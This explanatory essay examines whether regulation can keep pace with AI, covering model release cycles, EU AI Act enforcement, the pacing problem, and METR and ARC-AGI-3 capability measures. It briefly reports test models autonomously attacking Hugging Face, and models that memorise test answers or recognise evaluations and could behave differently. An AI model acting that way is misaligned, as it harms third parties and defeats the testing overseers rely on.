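# Whether governments can regulate AI as fast as it is deployed

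## What it means for government to keep up with AI

Companies release new artificial intelligence (AI) models every few weeks or months, while governments usually need years to turn a bill into an enforced rule. To keep up, officials would have to notice what new systems do, write rules for them and enforce those rules while the rules still matter.

Events in 2026 illustrate the gap between AI deployment and regulation. Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 on June 9 (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026), Fable 5.1 in the week of August 31 (Tauschek and Wong, *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup*, 2026), and Fable 5.2 on November 9 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, entered into force on August 1, 2024, but the European Commission, the EU's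 executive, began enforcing its rules for the makers of such models only on August 2, 2026 (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). Anthropic released the three versions of Fable within five months, about a fifth of that time, and the two years don't include drafting and negotiating the Act.

A new version of a model does not by itself make a rule obsolete. For example, a duty to publish a summary of training data works as well for Fable 5.2 as it did for Fable 5. The gap in speed between regulation and deployment matters when a new model can do something that the drafters of a rule did not foresee, or when it causes harm before a rule is in place.

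### The life of a model

A developer first trains a model by running enormous amounts of text, code and images through a neural network and adjusting the network until it performs well. Models that are among the most capable of their time are called frontier models. The EU AI Act uses a broader term, general-purpose AI model, for any model that can do many different tasks and that other firms can build into their products.

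An AI company's own staff usually get a new model first. Internal deployment, meaning a company's own use of a model, often starts before release and sometimes happens without any release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) called internal deployment a key source of both benefits and risks and found that its governance appeared to be absent. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that a company using its best models to speed up its own research is deciding, out of public view, which products will exist next year and how soon. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026) that Anthropic's own figures put the share of AI research and development that Claude could lead by itself at under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August.

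Release means making the model available to people outside the company, often in steps. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview a strictly limited distribution in early April 2026, according to *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*. Axios reported that the company considered no existing safeguards sufficient for general use at the time. Less than three months later, it released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that block hacking and sensitive questions about biology. OpenAI planned a similar approach for GPT-6 Astra, reserving the most advanced cybersecurity abilities for a handful of partners, Fortune (2026) reported. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. Anyone can then download and run such an open-weight model, and the release can't be reversed.

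After release, the technology spreads into regular use by firms, agencies and households, a process called diffusion. For some users this takes very little time. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models*, reported data from Vercel, which provides cloud services to software developers, showing that most AI traffic ran on models less than two months old. Developers can often switch models by changing a line of code, so Vercel's figure is probably at the fast end of the range. A hospital or a tax office will take longer because it has contracts, training and old software to deal with.

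### The life of a rule

A rule starts when somebody in a position to act notices a problem. Officials or legislators then draft a text, and a legislature or agency adopts it. Most laws set a later application date, when people must start to obey, to give firms time to prepare. Enforcement comes last and needs an authority with legal powers, staff and a case. It can start long after a law applies. The AI Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models applied for a full year before the Commission could punish a breach, as 高 (2026) explained in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

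The whole sequence can run quickly. In January 2026 the Commission opened a formal investigation into the social network X after manipulated sexually explicit images, and possibly child sexual abuse material, appeared there in connection with its AI tool Grok. *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports both that investigation and a new EU ban on AI systems that generate such material, which started to apply on December 2, 2026. Eleven months from investigation to binding ban is fast for the EU. It helped that the Commission could open its case at once under the Digital Services Act, an existing law on online platforms. The ban also passed as part of the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act that the Commission had already proposed in November 2025 (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). A separate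 bill would very likely have taken longer.

### Control before release and after it

Lawyers divide rules for products by when they apply. Ex ante control applies before a product reaches the public. For example, a company may not sell a medicine until a regulator has reviewed the results of its trials and approved it. Ex post control applies afterwards. If a defective kettle catches fire, the person it burns can sue the manufacturer, and the prospect of paying damages gives manufacturers a reason to build safer kettles.

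Choosing between approval before release and liability after harm is partly a choice about what a government has to know, and when. To approve a drug, officials must know which dangers to test for while hardly anyone has taken it, and testing delays patients' access to useful medicines. A court in a liability case knows the facts and can often apply an old law to a new product, but only after somebody has been hurt. Damages also work poorly when the harm is too large for any company to pay for or nobody can trace its source.

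The Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) compares AI with the car industry, where a US federal agency crashes cars carrying test dummies into walls, publishes the data and sets national safety standards. With AI, according to the article, the government has relied on voluntary measures. Under President Biden the leading companies agreed to share details of their models with the government, and in September 2026 President Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing". The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests that the companies run themselves or buy from vendors of their choice. "Entirely" is too strong, since government institutes test some models, but in most cases an AI company can still approve its own product, which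 a drug company cannot do.

### The main public bodies

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises makers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. The Commission set it up in January 2024, according to the OECD's entry *EU AI Office* (2026). Since August 2026 the Office has been able to demand documents, get access to models for testing, order corrective measures and fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

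The UK's AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests advanced models and advises the government on their risks. Companies often give it early access to their models. It does not license models or issue fines.

Its American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department, began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest name follows an executive order of September 29, 2026 that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the executive branch, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Super Intelligence* page. The centre's task is to make voluntary agreements with developers and to evaluate models for national security risks, such as cyberattacks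 and biological or chemical weapons, according to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

American state legislatures have no such laboratories, but they can pass binding laws. California's legislature matters most because several leading developers are headquartered there. Its law SB 53 covers the loss of human control over frontier systems, among other dangers.

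### Where a rule can meet a model

A government can in principle intervene at any stage of a model's life, but the tools it can use differ greatly between stages.

During training and internal deployment, governments mostly depend on what companies tell them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* finds that current laws exempt research and regulate deployment but don't clearly separate the two, so a company can use a model in its daily operations and still fall outside the rules. Models can do damage at this stage. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing planned and carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without any human instruction. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the attack from a company blog post.

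A government has the most leverage over a model just before its release, because one company still holds the only copies and wants to sell it. The European Commission can now evaluate a model before release and restrict access to it, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026). In the United States, the executive branch was so involved by July 2026 that Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* called the administration's permission the only important question about a new model. The British and American institutes also test models before release, but only with the companies' consent.

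A developer that runs a model on its own servers can still change it or switch it off for everyone after release. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 after its launch and later restored it, according to the announcements listed on the page for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. A developer can't do this with an open-weight model, because people can run their own copies. The Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and the American centre finished its assessment only afterwards, when anyone who wanted the model could already have it. The AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and another recent open model performed as well in cybersecurity as closed models from four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, a government that restricts one closed model to keep a dangerous cyber capability from the public gains some months, which it has to use to prepare,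 for example by getting software repaired.

As AI spreads, rules can reach the people who use it as well as those who build it. The AI Act requires chatbots to tell people that they are talking to a machine, and it classes software that sorts job applications as high-risk, with stricter duties to follow in December 2027. Governments have more time for rules like these, at least where adoption is slow, but they also have far more people to reach. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), most of this work falls to national authorities and will depend on member states giving them adequate resources.

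### Slowness, harm and competence

People who say that government cannot keep up with AI often conflate three claims that each need their own evidence: that law is slow, that its slowness causes harm, and that government would regulate AI well if it were faster.

Whether law is slow depends on which events are used to measure it. European law looks quick when measured from the first images on X to the Commission's investigation. The ban took another eleven months, and the time to the first fine under it is still unknown.

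It is harder to show that a delay caused harm, because that requires something bad to have happened that the missing rule would have prevented and nothing else did. Companies sometimes hold back on their own, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and older laws cover some of the risks. The attack on Hugging Face shows how hard it can be to tell whether a delay mattered. A European association of small technology firms pointed out that the attack came just days before the Commission gained the power to fine model makers, Tech Policy Press reported. Having that power earlier might not have prevented the attack. Benifei complained that the EU had not known about it, and a power to fine does little about an event that the regulator learns of from a blog. Earlier enforcement might have made OpenAI more careful or quicker to report, but no public evidence settles whether it would have.

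Speed would not guarantee good decisions either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which capabilities grow quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Acting early may therefore lock in ineffective measures, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Competence also depends on institutions. When the Associated Press wrote about CAISSI in November 2026, the centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, problems that passing laws faster would not fix.

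Which policies a person should favor depends partly on whether they think the problem is slow law or poor judgment. Someone who thinks the law is slow but trusts officials to judge well has reason to give them powers to act before models are released. Someone who thinks officials would judge badly may prefer the delay, or may want to fund staff and testing first. Counting model releases cannot settle this disagreement, because both sides already agree that models are released quickly.

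## The pacing problem

The pacing problem is the claim that technology changes faster than the laws and institutions that govern it. People made the same complaint about railways, computers and in vitro fertilisation before AI, and social scientists had a theory about it a century ago.

### Where the idea comes from

The American sociologist William Ogburn developed the idea at length in *Social Change* (1922). He distinguished a society's material culture, such as its factories, machines and houses, from its adaptive culture, the customs, laws and governments through which people adjust to those things. Material culture usually changes first, and adaptive culture follows after a delay that Ogburn called cultural lag.

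His main example was industrial accidents in the United States. When most people worked on farms or in small workshops, accidents were rare, and an injured worker could sue whoever was at fault under negligence law. Factories and railways made accidents common. But judges ruled for employers if the worker had accepted the ordinary risks of the job, had been partly careless, or had been hurt by a fellow worker's mistake. Workers' compensation eventually remedied this by paying injured workers without a lawsuit about fault.

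Ogburn tried to measure how late compensation laws came. About 3.5 million American men worked in industry, transport and trade in 1870. At the 1913 accident death rate of roughly one per thousand a year, about 3,500 of them would have died in 1870, which he thought enough to justify such laws. He dated the change in working conditions to 1850–70 and the change in the law to about 1915, a lag of 45 to 65 years. By the same method he estimated that accidents killed 300,000 men between 1870 and 1910.

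The remedy already existed, since Germany had a workers' compensation law in 1884. Ogburn blamed the delay on obstacles such as state legislatures that met only every two years and the split between the workers who needed the laws and the people who would pay for them. Courts also struck down early laws in Maryland, Montana and New York. Once the resistance gave way, the states moved quickly. None had a general compensation law in force before 1910, and 42 of the 48 had one by January 1922. Most of this lag therefore seems to have come from politics, and very little from the time needed to write laws.

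Any such measurement depends on judging when the law should have changed. Ogburn admitted that this was often a matter of opinion, and that a proposal for reform does not prove a lag. According to *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a thesis on the history of cultural lag, the concept outlived criticism of its subjectivity because it let social scientists take sides while appearing impartial. Anyone who calls AI law late must also judge when it was due.

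Ogburn's gaps eventually close, but Larry Downes, an American writer on business and technology, described one that keeps growing. His "law of disruption", from *The Laws of Disruption* (2009), holds that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, quoted it with approval in *Even Chinese Communists Understand the Fundamental Law of Disruption* (2011). Some of the slowness is intentional. Judges apply old precedents to new facts, and legislatures deliberate to curb passion and overreaction, according to a post on the blog of Stanford CIS (2008), a centre for internet law.

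The term "pacing problem" is most closely associated with *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), a book that the law professor Gary Marchant edited with Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert. It divides the problem in two: many laws are written as if conditions will not change, and the institutions that could update them are getting slower. For example, in 1958 the US Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in animals. Scientists soon learned that perhaps half of all chemicals do so at very high doses, but Congress did not update the ban until 1996. American agencies have slowed because they have to produce more and more analysis before they can issue a rule that will survive a court challenge.

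### The argument

Together, these writers' claims make an argument with four premises:

1. Technology changes faster than law.
2. The gap leaves some harms uncovered.
3. The gap is widening.
4. Nothing else fills it.

If all four are true, people will face more and more harms without protection, and governments will have to either make law differently or slow the technology down.

The claim that technology changes faster than law is true in an everyday sense but hard to make precise. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), the Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses objected that describing law and technology as being in a race assumes that the progress of each can be measured. An AI company can double its score on a test in a year, but contract law has no comparable score. Bennett Moses also pointed out that much new technology needs no legal response. The electric can opener required no new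 law, and traffic rules written before electric windows still apply to cars that have them.

### What goes wrong when technology changes

Bennett Moses asked what legal problems follow a new technology, instead of measuring speed. She found four that recur in fields as different as railways and genetic testing, and all four now occur with AI.

People may start doing something new that needs its own law. With open-weight models, for example, users can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot see how they use the model. Legislators had no reason to write a rule about this before such models existed.

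It may also be unclear how an existing law applies. AI companies train their models on text and images collected from the web, and American copyright law permits some copying as "fair use". Ryan Long notes in *AI v. the Law* that a lower federal court has ruled on whether this kind of collection qualifies, but the Supreme Court has not. Better drafting can't remove all such doubts, because nobody can define a word to fit every future invention. Bennett Moses describes a Tennessee divorce in which the couple had frozen embryos. The trial court treated the embryos as children and gave the mother custody, the appeal court gave the couple joint control, and the state's supreme court decided that embryos were neither persons nor property.

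Sometimes the law is clear but covers too much or too little. In Bennett Moses's example, a ban on vehicles in a park would keep out a silent, harmless "bubble car" and might let in a noisy one that hovers above the grass. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act covered too little. Tekla Emborg explained in Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023) that it addressed only systems designed for specific purposes and did not define general-purpose AI. ChatGPT appeared while the EU's institutions were still negotiating, and they argued about how to cover such models until the last weeks of 2023. Because the text was only a proposal, they could fix it before it bound anyone.

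Finally, a rule can become obsolete when the assumption behind it stops being true. The US Federal Rules of Evidence allow a witness who knows someone's voice to identify it on a recording. That was sensible when convincing imitations were rare, but now anyone can clone a voice cheaply with AI. The rule is less useful as a result, but not useless, because jurors can still doubt the recording.

Passing laws faster would fix only some of these problems. Rules that are obsolete or cover too much need narrowing or repeal, and a court can settle the fair use question without a new statute. The claim that the gap leaves harms uncovered applies mainly to new conduct and to rules that cover too little. In the other cases, the law already covers the conduct, but does so unclearly or unwisely.

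### Whether the gap is widening

Downes expects the gap to widen because anything that grows exponentially will outpace anything that grows in small steps. But the growth of law and technology cannot be compared this way without a common unit of measurement.

Marchant's book offers more evidence, mostly about technology. Over 250 years the number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years, and computing power and patent filings were also rising. These figures show that people invent more than they used to, but not that a law now takes longer to catch up with a harm. The book also reports that American rulemaking has slowed, but scholars dispute by how much and why.

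Regulation has been slow in some cases and fast in others. Workers' compensation took at least 45 years by Ogburn's estimate, while the EU's ban on AI systems that make sexually explicit images took eleven months. Legislators are proposing many AI laws, though a bill does not always become an enforced rule. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) counts hundreds of AI bills in Congress and the American states over the last few years, so many that lawmakers struggle to compare them.

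The claim that the gap between AI and regulation is widening is more convincing if it is about how many people a product reaches before lawmakers regulate it. Emborg reports on Verfassungsblog that Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million users, Instagram two and a half, and ChatGPT two months. If lawmakers take as long as they always have, a faulty product that spreads like ChatGPT will reach far more people in that time. The same delay can therefore do more harm, but how much more depends on how dangerous the product is, which user numbers don't measure.

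### Old law, new machines

Many lawyers would object that existing law already applies to AI. Fraud with a cloned voice is still fraud, and an employer that uses software to reject women still discriminates. Bennett Moses recalls that the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes made fun of a Vermont justice of the peace who could not decide a case about a butter churn because he found no law about churns, even though general law covered them. General law also covers chatbots. In November 2022 Air Canada's chatbot gave a grieving passenger wrong information about discounted fares. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal made the airline pay compensation under the ordinary law of negligent misrepresentation.

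A common objection to relying on courts is that they are slow and act only after somebody has been harmed. The chatbot case took 15 months to settle a dispute over a few hundred dollars. When an American appeals court ruled on Microsoft's conduct towards its competitors in 2001, the conduct was six years old, and the judges remarked that six years seemed like an eternity in the computer industry. Courts also disagree. According to the Stanford CIS post, American and French courts reached opposite conclusions in 2008 about eBay's liability for counterfeit goods, on nearly identical facts. Long adds that enforcement agencies may not be able to handle all the cases AI will produce, especially when scammers are hard to identify.

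The factory accidents Ogburn discussed are a better test than any of these, because general law had decades to deal with them. Negligence law applied to factories from the day they opened, but injured workers still lost to the employers' legal defences or faced long waits. Cases in Ohio took over a year on average, and legal costs took up between a tenth and a half of what American courts awarded. Even after New York reformed its law in the workers' favour, insurers there paid for only one in eight of the injuries reported to them.

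The objection therefore refutes the claim that no law applies to AI, but it doesn't show that the law protects people. That depends on whether victims can find out what happened, afford to sue, and win. A passenger with a screenshot of the chatbot's answer can do all three, but a job applicant rejected by a hidden scoring system may never learn that they had grounds to sue.

### The case for the gap

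Thierer accepts that technology outruns law but denies that this is usually bad. He thinks people should be free to try new technologies without asking permission, because officials cannot predict which will be useful, and most of the harms that critics predict either never happen or are ones people can adapt to. A slow legislature gives people time to find out whether a product is useful. It also puts pressure on politicians to change bad old rules, since they find it hard to ban something their voters have come to like. He has written about this pressure as "evasive entrepreneurialism".

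Supporters of light regulation often cite the internet. According to Carvão and colleagues, these supporters credit the American policy of shielding it from regulation in the 1990s with creating modern electronic commerce, while their opponents blame the lack of regulation of social media, and its protection from liability, for damage to mental health and democracy. Both may be right. If so, leaving a technology alone can bring large benefits and large harms, but the example doesn't show which will be larger for AI.

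A different argument for delay comes from distrust of regulators. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation tends to serve the regulated industry, because a few firms with a lot at stake lobby harder than millions of consumers with a little at stake each. Long writes that some people welcome the law's slowness for this reason, since an industry cannot capture a rule that does not exist. The large AI companies have the means to shape rules in their favour, but they can also influence whether rules exist at all by lobbying against bills that would restrain them.

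Thierer also argues that norms without the force of law help fill the gap. *Soft Law for Hard Problems*, which he wrote with Ryan Hagemann and Jennifer Skees, describes how such norms, including technical standards, codes of conduct and official guidance, already govern many new technologies. They can change quickly because no legislature has to vote on them. Many apply to AI. For example, leading developers have set themselves risk thresholds and have held back models that crossed them.

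Critics reply that nobody enforces these norms. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by 40 experts, found that developers define their own thresholds, without standardised tests or outside checks. Government experts mostly see the test results that companies choose to share, so safety assurance "largely depends on developer goodwill". Dozens of instruments for ethical AI are in use around the world, but they rarely include ways to measure whether they work.

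The reply is strong but slightly overstated, because existing law gives voluntary norms some force. In a negligence case, a court can treat an industry standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done, and a consumer agency can treat a broken public promise as deception. But somebody outside the company first has to discover that it broke its promise, which may never happen if the company runs the tests and chooses what to publish.

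### Who says so now

Carvão and colleagues treat the pacing problem as an established difficulty in regulating any emerging technology, made worse by how fast companies have released generative AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel created by the General Assembly in 2025, said that AI capabilities are outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt, GDN Online reported.

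Most of the panel's evidence concerns testing. Models now score almost perfectly on many standard tests, so those tests no longer show which of two strong models is better. Some models have memorised published answers. Others can recognise that they are being tested and could behave differently as a result. Methods for testing AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, are underdeveloped. Stanciuc (2026), in *The UN says AI is moving faster than the rules*, summed this up as a double lag, because regulation is behind and so is the research officials would need to write good rules. The panel makes a solid case that the research is behind. This affects law indirectly, since a legislature that cannot find out what a model does will struggle to regulate it well at any speed.

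The panel's discussion of the speed of policymaking relies partly on how quickly people adopted AI. The United Nations report notes that the World Wide Web took about 15 years to reach a billion users, while ChatGPT took two months to reach 100 million. Using different user totals exaggerates the contrast. According to the same report, over a billion people now use conversational AI every week, about three and a half years after ChatGPT's launch. Measured by the time taken to reach a billion users, AI still spread roughly four times as fast as the web.

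The panel may describe evidence but not prescribe policy. UN Secretary-General António Guterres did call for action when he presented the report in July 2026, telling governments "do not wait", according to UN News (2026). On November 23, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, he asked them to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He also wanted countries to share information about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Governments could start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

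Guterres said that the ability to govern AI must evolve as quickly as AI itself, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Taken literally, that standard is higher than necessary, since most new models don't require new law. Reports of near misses would help officials identify the models that do, however fast models change. A global agreement within a year would be hard to reach. The United Nations panel cites a count of 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. It also found that most governments, even in advanced economies, lack the technical staff to follow the technology.

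## Three measures of the pace of AI

The pace of AI can mean how quickly the best models become more capable, how often companies release new ones and at what price, or how quickly people and firms start to use them regularly. These speeds differ a lot. In 2026 the length of software tasks that leading models could complete was doubling about every four months, while the share of companies that saw any effect of AI on their profits stayed flat. How long a regulator has to act depends on which of these speeds a particular harm follows.

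### Capability

The best-known measure of capability comes from METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed rating a model by how long the tasks it can complete take a human. A model with a "50% time horizon" of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays software engineers and other specialists to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the time a task takes a human and *h* is the model's horizon, the predicted chance of success is

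p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. With β = 1, a model with a two-hour horizon would succeed on two thirds of one-hour tasks and one third of four-hour tasks.

The horizon describes how hard a task is. When models can do a task, they typically finish it several times faster than people. Most of the tasks come from programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers. The human times also come from people who are new to a project, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do a day of an experienced employee's work.

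METR (2026) estimated in January that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. At the faster rate, it would grow sevenfold in a year and almost fiftyfold in the two years between the AI Act's entry into force and the start of the Commission's enforcement against model makers.

The length of the horizon is much less certain than its growth. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, but the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and it had to guess how long many of them would take a human. By May 2026, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026)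 added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous outside analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the treatment of the human task times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, but that systematic errors in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is awkward for legislators, because applying a law above a certain capability requires measuring the level of capability, not its growth rate.

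Doublings of the time horizon are also not equal steps. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for models, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) makes the broader objection that no measure of AI capability has equal units like the degrees on a thermometer. If so, "twice as capable" has no exact meaning. But several imperfect measures moving the same way are still evidence, and Epoch AI, a research group, found strong signs of acceleration on three of the four measures it examined. It linked the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

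The trend is weakest for work that a computer cannot grade. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, Newsroom America reported. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark trends with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. An extrapolation for September 2026 gave a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's own figure and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes, respectively. The 26.7 hours is inferred from another index, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but a gap this large still suggests that models are far less reliable in ordinary office work than on tests.

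### Acceleration inside one company

METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main result was that scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

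In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders cannot fully check this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

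Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than twice the research work. Models improve through more computing power and better methods. If only the methods are improving faster, they have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so researchers need the equivalent of four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to roughly ten times because good ideas get harder to find. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its assessment, calls the number very uncertain. If it is right, Anthropic's researchers now do in about five weeks what used to take them a year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) shortened their forecasts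 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* after reading METR's estimate.

Regulators who only watch public models could miss much of this. The scores of Anthropic's internal models rule out the view that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Judging by public models alone, one could still argue for that view, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. News from inside a company can also arrive late. On November 5, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models of July 15, almost four months earlier, had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

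### A test that models nearly solved in eight months

ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into small interactive puzzle games without giving it the rules or the goal (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve all of the games and frontier models scored under 1%.

Scores since then have depended heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and controls what it can remember. The foundation's standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. OpenAI built a harness for its own models that keeps their earlier reasoning and compresses the history when it grows too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard got past the first level, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with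 OpenAI's harness.

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. GPT-6 Astra had already reached 99.9% with OpenAI's harness, according to Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra then became the first model to score 100%, though users complained of other faults, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026).

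The standard scores are better for comparing companies, but the adapted scores matter more when testing for dangerous abilities, because a determined attacker will also look for the best setup. On either set of scores, a legislature that had used ARC-AGI-3 in March as proof of what AI cannot do would have had to revise its view in less time than most bills take to reach a vote.

### Release and price

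Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August, Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, about two and a half to three and a half months apart. Opus 4.7 followed in the spring. Claude Fable 5.1 came nearly three months after Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 a little over two months after that. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 and at least seven numbered versions in between, or about one every two months.

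Anthropic's release intervals have therefore hardly changed, so any acceleration has to come from larger improvements from one version to the next. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, a model released two and a half months after its predecessor can do tasks about one and a half times as long. Testers struggle to keep up even when releases are steady. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure one model, and at one point had no results for either Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

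Falling prices matter as much as new versions because they determine who can afford a given ability. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $10,000 today would cost about $770 in a year and $60 in two. Some prices have fallen much faster. The cost of answering a question on a PhD-level science test with 75% accuracy was about 30 cents in January 2025 and fell to 0.04 cents in less than eighteen months.

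Open-weight models spread the same abilities beyond the developer's control. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models on December 3. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. For cybersecurity alone, Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months in October, close to the AI Security Institute's earlier finding of four to seven. By these estimates, holding back a closed model gives a government perhaps half a year before open-weight models catch up, and less if the lag in cybersecurity shrinks to match the general one.

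### Diffusion

Survey results on AI use vary widely. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. Gallup, in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), found that 53% of American employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on operating profit, a share no higher than before.

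These figures are compatible because they measure different things. The Census Bureau counts firms, and most American firms are tiny. Suppose an economy has one company with 900 workers and nine with ten workers each. If only the big company adopts AI, 10% of firms use it, but that one firm employs 91% of workers. Workers can also use a chatbot that their employer never bought. Gallup's 53% includes people whose only use of AI since January was asking a chatbot to rewrite three emails. McKinsey asks about profit, which AI may not change until a firm has reorganised its work. Profit can also stay flat if competitors adopt the same tools and cut their prices.

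Adoption also varies by industry. According to the Census Bureau, over 60% of computing and publishing firms use AI. The developers in Vercel's data switch to new models within about two months, while most firms overall do not use AI.

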